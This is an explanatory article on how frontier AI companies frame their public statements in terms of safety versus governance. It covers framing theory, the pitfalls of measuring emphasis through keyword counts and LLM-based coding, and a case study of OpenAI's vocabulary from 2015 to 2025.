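# Safety and Governance Framing in the Public Statements of Frontier AI Companies

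## What safety framing and governance framing mean

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They regularly publish posts, essays, policies and technical reports about the dangers of their own products. Much of this writing presents AI as a source of hazards that engineers must find and reduce. Some of it presents AI as a question of who gets to decide, and under what rules. The balance between the two matters for more than public relations. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) argues that because no binding global regulation exists, policymakers, researchers and the public often rely on the companies' own accounts of safety.

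Two statements from 2026 illustrate the difference. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "whether we lose control of a model" depends on the care its developers take in training it, on people's ability to look inside it, and on the developers' willingness to hold it back when something looks wrong. In April, OpenAI's *Our principles* (2026) described a choice about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Power could be "held by a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence", or people could hold it in a decentralized way.

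Both passages concern control. In Amodei's, the danger is that people will lose control of a machine, so a reader looks for training methods, inspection tools and a developer willing to stop. His "we" covers everyone, as if Anthropic and the public had the same interests in the matter. In OpenAI's passage, the danger is that a machine that works properly will serve too few owners, so a reader looks for the owners and for anyone who could overrule them.

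Safety framing and governance framing are two ways of presenting a subject, and both companies use both. Amodei has also written about the need for checks on corporate power, and OpenAI published a call for limits on superintelligence on the same day that Amodei's November essay appeared.

### What a frame is

Communication researchers call a way of presenting a subject a frame. De Vreese and Lecheler note in *Framing Theory* that researchers have never agreed on a single definition, but the one political communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) gives in *Framing* suits company statements. On his definition, writers frame a subject when they "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", where salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable. The selection promotes a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy, and often several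 of these. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American foreign news. Journalists presented certain civil wars as the problem, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned atheistic aggression and endorsed American support for the other side.

The choice of which facts to mention can greatly change people's decisions. Entman recounts an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked subjects to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One program had a certain outcome and the other was a gamble. The certain program was chosen by 72% when it was described as saving 200 lives, but by 22% when the same outcome was described as 400 deaths.

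Framing depends as much on what a writer leaves out as on what the writer includes. Entman observes that before the Gulf War of 1991, American news presented two remedies, war soon or sanctions with war likely later, and left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. OpenAI's choice between a handful of companies and "people" similarly leaves out a landscape of many competing providers, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification*. This omission lets OpenAI remain a central provider while presenting itself as a vehicle for decentralization. Later, in November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* did mention competition, crediting it with helping to prevent a concentration of power.

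Entman's cautions about framing apply directly to company statements. A single sentence may serve several of the four framing functions, and many sentences serve none. Writers frame both consciously and unconsciously, so a frame in a text is weak evidence of a plan, and its presence doesn't show that readers adopted it. Entman also warns against simply counting terms, because one well-placed sentence can outweigh a dozen routine ones.

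*Safety framing* presents AI as a source of hazards that someone must find, test for and reduce. The hazards range from everyday misuse to catastrophic risk, which is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, loss of human control over AI or the collapse of institutions. The cause is typically a flaw in the model or an attacker who exploits it, the moral failing is carelessness, and the remedy is mostly technical. *Governance framing* presents AI as a question of who decides, under what rules, and with what oversight and accountability. The problem is unchecked power or a missing rule, and the remedy is an institution with the power to block decisions. *Social-impact framing* presents AI through its effects on rights, fairness, work, privacy, culture or the distribution of power. A writer using this frame usually starts from the people affected and may have no particular remedy in mind.

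Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) covers all three, moving from tests for dangerous models to income support for displaced workers, and then to limits on what states and companies may do with AI.

### Several meanings of "safety" and "governance"

A company may use *safety* more loosely than the definition above, to mean content moderation, child protection or product reliability as well as the prevention of catastrophe. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied OpenAI's public writing and grouped "safe", "safety" and "safely" under a single concept. Their collection includes an article titled *OpenAI's Commitment to Child Safety*, and a mention of safety there counts toward the same total as one in a post about biological weapons.

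People disagree about how broadly to define "safety". In March 2024, Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* quoted Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, who complained of a "purposeful confusion of terms" between threats to civilization and the diversity of people in generated images. The same article cited Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, as a supporter of a broader meaning. Whatever one makes of its politics, Solana's complaint is relevant to word counts, because a total for "safety" cannot show which meaning the writer intended. But a narrow definition also has a drawback, since it excludes discrimination from the start.

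Researchers define safety very differently. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) restrict safety research to work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and they classify ordinary reliability separately. They chose this narrow definition because it matches the policies in which frontier developers say which risks will trigger action. Some of those policies are broader, however. Silva and Oduro note that the chipmaker NVIDIA's framework covers unlawful discrimination at scale and that the developer Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes.

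De and colleagues, by contrast, collected pages from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic using seven search words, including "trust", "transparency" and "accountability", and kept relevant pages even if they did not contain the word "safety". This choice is defensible because the companies discuss these topics together. But a search for "accountability" is bound to return some discussion of governance, so finding governance in the collection is not enough to show that the companies regard it as part of safety.

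Governance can be internal or external, depending on whether the company can change the arrangement by itself. *Internal governance* consists of a company's own boards, committees and policies, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that, according to Amodei, is meant to hold the company to its mission. *External governance* consists of laws, regulators, courts and outside auditors that can bind a company. An evaluator that a company invites in and can later dismiss counts as internal, even if its judgment is independent. In his June essay, Amodei treats the flexibility of voluntary frameworks as a merit because developers can drop requirements that turn out to matter little, but it also lets them drop those that turn out to be expensive.

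Statements about internal governance often use safety language. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2026) gave a risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" as his reason for joining OpenAI's nonprofit board and its safety committee. Although the post is about joining an oversight body, his argument for doing so is almost entirely about that risk.

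Some studies also use governance only as a topic label. Silva and Oduro's scheme places 183 papers under "Governance & Law" within AI ethics and 28 under "Technical Governance & Policy" within AI safety. The label covers different work in the two fields. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found that ethics researchers mostly treat governance as a way to assign liability and keep someone accountable, while safety researchers are more concerned with technical robustness and reliability over a system's life. Wilfley and colleagues track "governance" as a keyword in company text, so a reference to a board committee counts the same as one to an act of Congress.

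### Two research communities, two vocabularies

Some of this confusion arose because AI safety and AI ethics developed as separate fields, and the companies drew on them unevenly. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who saw advanced AI as a threat to human existence. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned this concern into an engineering agenda, with problems such as reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. AI ethics came out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science, and focused on the fairness, accountability and transparency of systems already in use. Ethics researchers are therefore more likely to notice that a system reproduces existing inequities, while safety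 researchers look for a badly specified objective.

Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, so at Anthropic, at least, the same person helped shape both the company's vocabulary and the research field's. A shortage of ethics words in Anthropic's statements may therefore come partly from training and habit, as well as from any wish to avoid the subject.

By 2023 some researchers were trying to bring the fields together. Alondra Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar argued in *Science* that year for what they called sociotechnical AI safety. According to Lazar's summary, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, the article rejects a narrow technical approach and places the risks of AI within the larger social systems it belongs to. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* applies this view to governance, arguing that a technical agenda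 alone cannot settle what accountability the companies owe. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) reports on a November 2023 meeting at Stanford between safety researchers and researchers on fairness and accountability.

Safety and ethics research remain largely separate. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. The separation is somewhat weaker than this suggests, since about half of the researchers with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how far each of 3,536 papers engaged with the other field's positions, and they checked a subset by hand. The model classified 95.4% as disengaged. This need not reflect hostility, since a paper on the robustness of image classifiers has little reason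 to discuss racial justice, and vice versa. Still, 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

Silva and Oduro studied the vocabulary of conference paper abstracts. Safety researchers described what a model does, using terms such as "attacks", "outputs" and "jailbreak" (a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards), while ethics researchers described who is affected, using terms such as "bias", "fairness" and "groups". Only 8.8% of safety papers used any ethics vocabulary. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the papers these conferences accepted in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, and by then had overtaken ethics papers, 1,282 to 1,213. A company that wrote mostly in safety terms in 2025 was therefore consistent with a shift in the research literature.

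### Kinds of statement and their readers

Companies also adjust their language for different readers. The table lists the main kinds of public statement and who is most likely to read each.

| Kind of statement | Likely readers |
|---|---|
| Blog posts and other web articles | Users, customers, journalists, job applicants |
| Executives' essays and social media posts | Politicians, journalists, investors, rival developers |
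| Testimony | Legislators, on the public record |
| Policy submissions and agendas | Officials and staff who draft rules |
| Safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that trigger safeguards | Regulators, outside safety researchers, the company's own staff |
| Model reports, which describe the tests on a particular model | Researchers, evaluators, business customers |
| Annual reports | Shareholders and financial regulators |

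The right-hand column involves some guesswork. De and colleagues sorted their 75 documents into 38 updates, 28 perspective pieces and 9 help and research pages, but said they could not be certain of the intended audience for any of them. Wilfley and colleagues distinguished more simply between writing for a general audience and writing for academics.

A document's type affects its framing. A safety framework can be expected to focus mostly on safety, while a policy agenda can cover more. OpenAI's (2026) public policy agenda, published in June, lists both resistance to the concentration of power and resilience to new risks among its five principles. Authorship also complicates comparisons between companies. De and colleagues took material only from company websites, to exclude personal views that the institution might not share. This rule would exclude the essays Amodei publishes on a personal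 site but include OpenAI's statement of November 30, which has the names of Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI at the top. A comparison of the two companies under this rule would therefore omit some of the most explicit writing on governance from Anthropic's side.

### Where the frames overlap

Some statements fit both definitions. In his June essay, Amodei argues that frontier models, like airplanes, "should be required to go through technical testing and auditing", and that their release should be blocked if they fail. On Entman's account, this argument belongs to both frames because the problem is a hazard, which falls under safety, and the remedy is a binding rule, which falls under governance. There is no need to assign it to only one.

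The same essay shows how a keyword count can misclassify a passage. Amodei worries that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies" and calls for checks and balances on each. A keyword count would classify this passage as safety framing because it contains the word "safely", but most human readers would classify it as governance framing because its subject is power.

OpenAI's *Our principles* is harder to classify. In it, OpenAI expects to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to "sufficiently solve serious alignment, safety or societal problems before proceeding further" (quoted in Euronews, 2026). Alignment here means making an AI system pursue what people intend. The sentence explicitly addresses safety and social impact. It also includes governments as partners, but it gives them no power to stop anything and leaves open who judges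 when a problem is sufficiently solved. A coder would mark it as governance framing if any public role in decisions were enough, but not if the term required binding authority.

OpenAI's statement of November 30 cites human empowerment as a reason to "place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". A limit on capability is a safety measure, and the worry about human agency is partly social. The governance element is who would set the limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want the developers to agree on it among themselves. Such an agreement would go beyond any one company's internal governance, but without a law or an enforceable contract, no outsider could hold the signatories to it. It does not fit well under either internal or external governance, and a careful coder would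 need a separate category for it.

The classification also depends on the size of the unit being coded. Amodei's sentence about losing control of a model is safety framing, but it comes from an essay that Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported as mainly a proposal for legislation. A researcher who codes sentences could therefore classify the essay differently from one who codes whole documents.

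The frames overlap, so any measurement needs a rule for texts that use both. A researcher can count a mixed text under both frames, put it in a separate class, or assign it to whichever frame dominates. The choice can change the result, as the studies of the research literature show. Roytburg and Miller kept a mixed class of 609 papers and found the two fields nearly equal, with 2,874 purely safety papers and 2,959 purely ethics papers. Silva and Oduro gave each paper one main focus and counted 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. The two collections differ somewhat but draw on many of the same conferences over the same years. When Silva and Oduro compared the two classifications, the ethics labels agreed closely. Silva and Oduro's safety class was smaller because Roytburg and Miller had included work on robustness and explainability in theirs. Company statements pose the same problem,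 so anyone who reports that a company talks more about safety than about governance has to say how they classified mixed sentences, such as the one on mandatory testing.

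## How researchers measure emphasis in company texts

To compare how much a company talks about safety and governance, a researcher chooses documents, cleans the text, lists words that represent each concept, and decides how to treat sentences that mention both. The researcher then counts the words, adjusts for the amount of text, checks the results against human readers' judgments, and compares years or companies. A mistake at any step can produce a difference in emphasis that comes only from the method.

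### Choosing and cleaning the documents

Wilfley and colleagues collected the 424 articles from December 2015 to July 2025 that were available in the News and Research sections of OpenAI's website. They added research publications that OpenAI wrote or co-wrote. One reason they chose OpenAI was its dated public archive, which lets researchers put the texts in chronological order. However, the archive contains only what the company has kept online. The collection also ends partway through 2025, so a lower total for that year is not evidence of a decline.

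Comparing companies is harder, because the same method may find more of one company's writing than of another's. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research from five companies and six universities in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. Their main source, the open paper database OpenAlex, contained nothing from Anthropic, so they also gathered papers from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI, but not Meta. They acknowledge that the sample probably understates the impact of corporate research. They divided credit for joint work by each institution's share of the authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

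Some researchers use a search engine to select documents. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied which AI risks 200 of the world's largest listed companies acknowledge in public. They ran two Google searches on each company's website and kept at most the first 80 results per company. The searches found nothing relevant for several companies, so the team also retrieved annual reports by hand, used AI agents to look for further documents, and emailed the companies to ask what was missing. The website searches supplied 257 of the 539 documents.

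The choice of search terms can also skew results. One of the two queries searched for pages that contained "AI" and at least one of ten other terms, which included "governance", "policy" and "ethic" but not "safety". This suited a study of risk acknowledgement, but the same documents could overrepresent governance if a researcher reused them to compare it with safety.

How researchers clean a text before counting its words affects the results. Wilfley and colleagues put everything in lower case, removed punctuation, digits and leftover web code, and reduced words to their dictionary forms, so that "risks" counted as "risk". They dropped footnotes and reference lists because counting them would attribute the vocabulary of cited works to OpenAI. They also removed very common English words, along with "openai" and "gpt". Removing these words lowers the total word count, so any rate calculated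 afterward is higher than it would be for the full text. Two studies that treat common words differently can therefore report different rates for the same page.

### Building and testing a dictionary

A keyword dictionary is a list of words grouped under concepts. Wilfley and colleagues built their dictionary of 75 concepts by hand. A valid dictionary has to find most of the text about a concept (sensitivity), and most of what it finds has to be about that concept (precision).

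To test their search terms, Saeri and colleagues collected documents they already knew to be relevant from ten varied companies. They then measured the share of those documents that each candidate set of terms retrieved (sensitivity) and the share of its results that were relevant (precision). They prioritized sensitivity, which made sense because a person would later discard the irrelevant results. A plain word count has no such screening step, so irrelevant matches inflate the total.

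Words with several senses reduce precision the most. In reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and reward, a "policy" is the rule by which a system picks its actions. Wilfley and colleagues counted the word 143 times in OpenAI's web articles for 2017, mostly in this sense, and 122 times for 2024, when uses concerning governance and compliance had become common. The totals are similar even though the subject changed. Names also distort the counts, since every reference to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a governance body, adds one to the count for "safety". Counting phrases such as "policy gradient" and "policy proposal" separately removes some of these errors.

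The length of each word list also matters. A dictionary with forty safety terms and eight governance terms favors safety regardless of the documents' content. One check is to drop words at random and see whether the result stays about the same. Kostikova, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration*, recalculated their trends from 200 random subsets of their keywords. On average, the new trends correlated with the original at 0.93 for expressions of solidarity with migrants and 0.88 for expressions of anti-solidarity, where 1 would be a perfect match.

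A result can pass this test and still rest on a poor definition. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) argues that neither a more accurate model nor a later statistical correction can remove bias that comes from a badly conceived category. If a codebook puts different meanings of "safety" in one category, even perfect coding will not separate them.

### Turning counts into measures

A raw count of mentions grows whenever a company publishes more, so researchers normalize it by dividing by another quantity. The result depends heavily on which quantity they choose. For example, a hypothetical company publishes 50 documents totaling 100,000 words in year one, with 200 safety mentions and 20 governance mentions. In year two, it publishes 200 documents totaling 400,000 words, with 400 safety mentions and 60 governance mentions. Governance words appear in 10 documents in the first year and 50 in the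 second.

| Measure | Formula | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count, safety | number of mentions | 200 | 400 |
| Raw count, governance | number of mentions | 20 | 60 |
| Rate per 1,000 words, safety | mentions ÷ total words × 1,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Rate per 1,000 words, governance | mentions ÷ total words × 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Share of documents, governance | documents with at least one mention ÷ all documents | 20% | 25% |
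| Emphasis ratio | safety mentions ÷ governance mentions | 10 | 6.7 |

The company's discussion of safety doubled by one measure and halved by another. The governance figures are harder to summarize, because the raw count triples and the share of documents mentioning governance rises, while the rate falls by a quarter. The company now brings up governance in more of its documents but says less about it in each.

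The emphasis ratio is the most direct measure of balance, because both counts come from the same text and its length cancels out. Its weakness is that the denominator is small, so a few words can change the ratio a lot. If the company had used governance words ten more times in year one, perhaps in a single post about regulation, the ratio would already have been 6.7 and there would be no change to explain. The ratio also doesn't show whether governance words became more common or safety words less common, so it needs to appear next to the two rates.

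Wilfley and colleagues published annual word counts without dividing them by the total number of words. This doesn't affect their comparison of two words within the same year, but it makes a rise in one word's count from year to year harder to interpret, because the rise may reflect a change in emphasis, growth in output, or both.

### Methods that go beyond counting

A dictionary can detect only what its makers thought to include. Embeddings partly solve this problem. A model converts each phrase into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. Wilfley and colleagues converted common two-word and three-word phrases, then ran HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups without a preset number of groups. They read each group and named it, for example "Reinforcement Learning Policy". The method can reveal themes that nobody listed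 in advance, and it can separate senses of a word that a count would merge.

Embeddings can also track change. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh calculated how similar AI safety papers and AI ethics papers were in each year. Researchers could compare a company's posts with a regulator's documents in the same way, without choosing keywords. But texts on similar subjects don't necessarily agree. A post that calls for binding rules would probably score as similar to one that calls them premature.

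Unlike a word count, a language model can apply a written definition to a whole passage, so it can identify an argument about who should decide even if the word "governance" never appears. Saeri and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to determine whether each passage acknowledged an AI risk and, if so, which of 24 risks it was. Their rules excluded statements that a company was only reproducing from someone else, such as a shareholder proposal, and a word count cannot distinguish these from the company's own statements.

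Some studies require the model to support each label with a quotation. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) did this when it used Anthropic's Claude models to code AI risks in company filings. Quotations make mistakes easier to find, but a model can quote accurately and still choose the wrong label. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) used a Claude model to help trace changes in frontier developers' safety frameworks. Zhu ran 2,130 checks of its quotations against the documents and noted that these checks established only that the quotations were faithful.

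Human coders remain the standard against which researchers judge the model. They are slow, and they disagree, so a study has to report how often. Simple percentages flatter them. Suppose two coders each read 100 passages and each mark 10 as governance framing, but only 5 of those are the same passages. They agree on 90 of the 100, mostly because most passages have nothing to do with governance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

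kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two coders who each marked 10% of passages at random would agree 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). If two coders each mark 10% of passages and agree 90% of the time, kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44. This describes their agreement much better than the 90% figure does, because half of the passages each coder flagged were not flagged by the other.

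Saeri and colleagues measured agreement on whether a passage acknowledged any risk. They found kappas of 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and individual people, and of 0.43 to 0.72 between one person and another. The model did well by this measure, but the disagreement between people makes their judgments an uncertain standard.

High agreement also doesn't guarantee that the coding is correct. Zhu ran the same model over the same material three times and measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can handle more than two coders. On whether a developer had announced a given change, the runs reached 0.86 overall, but only 0.76 to 0.80 on the cases that required a real choice. No person other than Zhu coded the material independently, so the figures show only that the model applied the codebook consistently.

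Some features of a text do not show up with any of these methods. De and colleagues used critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading that examines how wording assigns authority, responsibility and blame. A close reader can notice that "users must act responsibly" shifts a burden from the company to its customers, which a count would record as one mention of responsibility. However, close reading does not produce a rate that researchers could compare across ten years of posts.

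### How classification errors distort a share

Even a good classifier can give a badly wrong total. Let *p* be the true share of passages that use governance framing. The classifier catches some of them (its true-positive rate) and wrongly flags some of the others (its false-positive rate). The share that the study reports is then:

observed share = (true-positive rate × *p*) + (false-positive rate × (1 − *p*))

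If 10 of 100 passages use governance framing, a classifier with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% will correctly flag 9 of those 10 and wrongly flag 9 of the other 90. A study that counts the flagged passages will report 18%, nearly double the true share, and half of the passages it counts will not use governance framing.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that errors of this kind inflate low shares and deflate high ones. For the classifier above, shares below 50% come out too high and shares above 50% too low, which can make an imbalance look smaller than it is. If safety framing appears in 60% of passages and governance framing in 10%, the measured shares would be 58% and 18%. Safety framing would seem about three times as common as governance framing, when it is actually six times as common.

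If researchers know the error rates, they can reverse the calculation:

*p* = (observed share − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

In this example, the corrected share is (0.18 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10), which equals the true 10%. In practice, researchers estimate the error rates by having people label a sample of the same material, which adds uncertainty. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a somewhat worse classifier, researchers needed about 200 human-labeled items to get an interval less than ten percentage points wide.

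The correction divides by the gap between the true-positive and false-positive rates, so it becomes unstable when that gap is small (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). With a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 40%, an error of one percentage point in the observed share becomes an error of five points in the corrected share.

The correction can also reduce the estimate for a rare frame to zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer review, used the correction to estimate how often items from different reviewers were similar. Its classifier wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, a false-positive rate of 3.2%, so the researchers set any observed share below 3.2% to zero. If a company used governance framing in 1% of its passages, its estimated share could easily become zero in the same way.

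### How changing errors create a false trend

If a classifier's error rates stay constant, the measured trend is smaller than the true one but still has the right direction. But if the rates change, the measurements can show a trend that doesn't exist. Suppose the true share of governance framing stays at 10% for two years, but the classifier's false-positive rate drops from 10% to 5%. The observed share falls from 18% to 13.5%. Correcting both years with the first year's error rates makes the false decline larger, because the corrected share falls from 10% to 4.4%. The study would report that the company had cut its governance framing by more than half, although the true share had not changed.

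A classifier's error rate can change over time. In *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) point out that a commercial model can change without notice and that older versions may disappear. Running one fixed version over every year's text solves that problem, but the error rate can still change if companies start using terms that the classifier handles badly.

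To check a model's labels, Fang and colleagues recommend a human-labeled sample that covers each period the study will compare and excludes any examples used to write the prompt. They also advise setting the required level of agreement in advance, so that nobody can accept a poor result afterward. *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a study of English grammar, provides an example of such a check. The researchers sorted the model's errors by decade and type of text, and found no clustering in time.

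The study of German parliamentary debates shows that models can label passages accurately and still produce inaccurate trends. The best models matched human coders about as well as the coders matched one another. Yet for the eight finer subtypes of solidarity and anti-solidarity, the trends from GPT-5's labels correlated with the human trends at only 0.49 on average. When Kostikova and colleagues combined the labels of three other models with human labels for about a fifth of the passages, drawn equally from every decade, the correlation rose to 0.76. The corrected estimates were least stable for rare labels, so they may also be unstable for governance framing in texts that seldom use it.

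Without new human labels for each period, a researcher has to assume that something stayed the same. The correction formula assumes fixed error rates, while another approach assumes that a given classifier score always has the same probability of being right. Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, simulated what happens when the assumption is wrong. In one case, the true share rose from 20% to 60%, but a weak classifier with the wrong assumption estimated the new share at 24%. In another, the true share rose from 31% to 33%, but the estimate was 98%. With a strong classifier, the same mistakes gave estimates of 53% and 63% when the true share was about 60% in both cases, so a better classifier reduces some of the error from a wrong assumption.

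The same reasoning applies to comparisons between companies. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that if errors correlate with what the researcher is comparing, the conclusion can be wrong however small the average error is. Zhu's study may have this problem, because a Claude model coded the texts and Anthropic, which makes Claude, had published more framework versions than any other developer. The study has no evidence that the model favored Anthropic, but ruling this out would require human labels for each company.

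Using a model to label framing is also unusually risky. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 models, then checked whether hypothesis tests on the models' labels gave the same results as tests on human labels. Labels from the strongest models led to wrong conclusions for about 31% of the hypotheses, and for more than 65% in some set-ups when the task was identifying frames. By choosing among models and prompts, the researchers could produce a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no effect existed. A critic who expects a company to neglect governance could therefore get that result without meaning to cheat, so there is good reason to fix the model and prompt before looking at any results. The researchers also found that using 100 human labels alone protected against false positives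 better than using a much larger set of model labels, but missed more real differences.

### When the documents change

A trend can also come from a change in the mix of documents. Suppose a company's policy posts mention governance 2 times per 1,000 words and its product posts 0.1 times, and neither rate ever changes. If product posts grow from half of all the text to nine-tenths, the overall rate falls from 1.05 to 0.29. Researchers can remove this effect by comparing policy posts only with other policy posts, or by recalculating both years as if the mix had stayed the same. The unadjusted rate is still useful for measuring what the company's readers see, which changes as product posts are added even if authors write about governance as before.

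A collection of documents built to describe one moment is a poor basis for measuring trends. Saeri and colleagues could drop a document if a newer version had replaced it, which is appropriate for describing early 2026. Two-thirds of their documents date from 2025, so sorting them by year would show a surge in 2025 that largely reflects how the team built the collection.

Companies also edit what they have already published. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a safety framework file with changed text at the same web address or under the same version label. To track such changes, Zhu stored every file with its hash, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if the file does. Zhu also recovered older copies from the Internet Archive, but could not find three known versions. Without such a check, a researcher who collects a 2019 page in 2025 may attribute later wording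 to 2019.

A company can change a post's label without changing its text. In 2023, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post about AI that could match people across most kinds of work, and tagged it "Safety & Alignment". Wilfley and colleagues compared the live page with an archived copy and found that the tag is now only "Safety". A study that used OpenAI's tags to select posts about alignment would have included this one in 2023 and missed it two years later.

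## OpenAI's vocabulary from 2015 to 2025

Wilfley and colleagues studied how OpenAI's use of "ethics", "safety", "alignment" and related words changed between its founding in December 2015 and July 2025. Safety words dominated by the end of that period. In its 2024 web articles, OpenAI used "safe", "safety" and "safely" 687 times, "governance" 18 times, and words built on "ethic" 7 times. The gap between safety and governance is real, although its size depends heavily on which words are counted as governance terms. "Ethics" is also scarce, but its scarcity supports much less than Wilfley and colleagues conclude.

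### What the researchers read

The study's word counts cover 424 web articles and 180 publications. Of the publications, 137 were preprints (papers posted online before a journal accepts them) and 43 were documents linked from OpenAI's website. The researchers closely read only 30 of these publications. They selected the 31 that contained "ethics" or a related word such as "ethical" or "unethical", then dropped one because they could not reach it through OpenAI's website.

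This selection doesn't affect the counts, which include all 180 papers, but it limits the close reading. The papers that contain "ethics" can show how OpenAI uses the word, but not how it writes about discrimination or surveillance in the 149 papers that don't contain it.

The researchers also manually audited every web article that contained an "ethic-" word or that OpenAI had filed under "ethics and safety" in its Research section or "safety" in its News section. For each article, they noted where the word appeared (title, header, diagram or body) and whether other moral language, such as "values" or "norms", appeared with it. At least two of them discussed each ambiguous case, but they report no kappa or other measure of agreement.

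Besides keeping a dated archive, OpenAI met three other conditions that Wilfley and colleagues set for choosing a case: it trained models at the frontier, those models passed a computing-power threshold from the EU's AI Act, and it had used words like "ethics" and "safety" publicly for at least five years. Because the study covers only one company, it can't show whether OpenAI's balance of words is unusual or typical of frontier developers.

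### Safety against governance

In OpenAI's first years, its website seldom mentioned safety, apart from scattered phrases such as "concrete safety problem". "Alignment" rarely appeared until 2019 and reached 57 mentions in 2022. Mentions of safety and risk rose sharply after 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and both peaked in 2024, when "risk" reached 386. "Responsible" climbed to about 50 mentions a year from 2023. Wilfley and colleagues describe "governance" as scarce until a visible uptick in 2023 and 2024. This is true of the two years combined, but mentions fell from 2023 to 2024.

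The table gives their counts for web articles and two emphasis ratios calculated from those counts. One divides safety mentions by mentions of "governance" alone, and the other divides them by mentions of "governance" and "policy" combined.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Governance | 33 | 18 | 5 |
| Policy | 92 | 122 | 57 |
| Safety ÷ governance | 11.6 | 38.2 | 64.4 |
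| Safety ÷ (governance + policy) | 3.1 | 4.9 | 5.2 |

Safety leads governance on both ratios in every year, and its lead grows. Both ratios use the same articles and differ only in whether "policy" counts as a governance word. On the narrow ratio, which excludes "policy", safety's lead more than quintuples, and a critic could fairly write that governance had almost vanished from OpenAI's website. When "policy" is included, the lead grows by about two thirds, and governance looks like a minor subject that safety outgrew.

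The counts are not adjusted for how much OpenAI published, which does not affect the ratios between words but makes the trends in single words less certain. "Governance" fell from 33 uses in 2023 to 18 in 2024, so its rate also fell unless OpenAI published about 45% fewer words in 2024, which is hard to believe of a growing company. "Safety" rose by 79%, but its rate rose only if OpenAI's total output grew by less than 79%, and output could plausibly have grown by more or less than that. The study's headline finding, the rise of "safety", is therefore less well established than the decline of "governance".

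According to the study, OpenAI filed 13 News articles from 2023 under "safety" and only 10 from 2024, yet mentions of safety grew by 79%. Either the posts became longer or mentioned safety more frequently, or much of the growth came from posts that OpenAI filed elsewhere, such as product announcements. Total words per year would help to decide which, but the final version of the study, which Wilfley and colleagues published in the journal *Information Research* in March 2026, repeats the raw counts of the January version and adds no totals. The researchers have released their code, so someone could rerun the collection and record the totals.

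The 2025 counts for both words stop in July, so their ratio needs no correction for the missing months. At the same pace, OpenAI would have ended the year with about 550 mentions of "safety", still fewer than in 2024. The ratio is a weak measure, however, because it rests on only five mentions of "governance".

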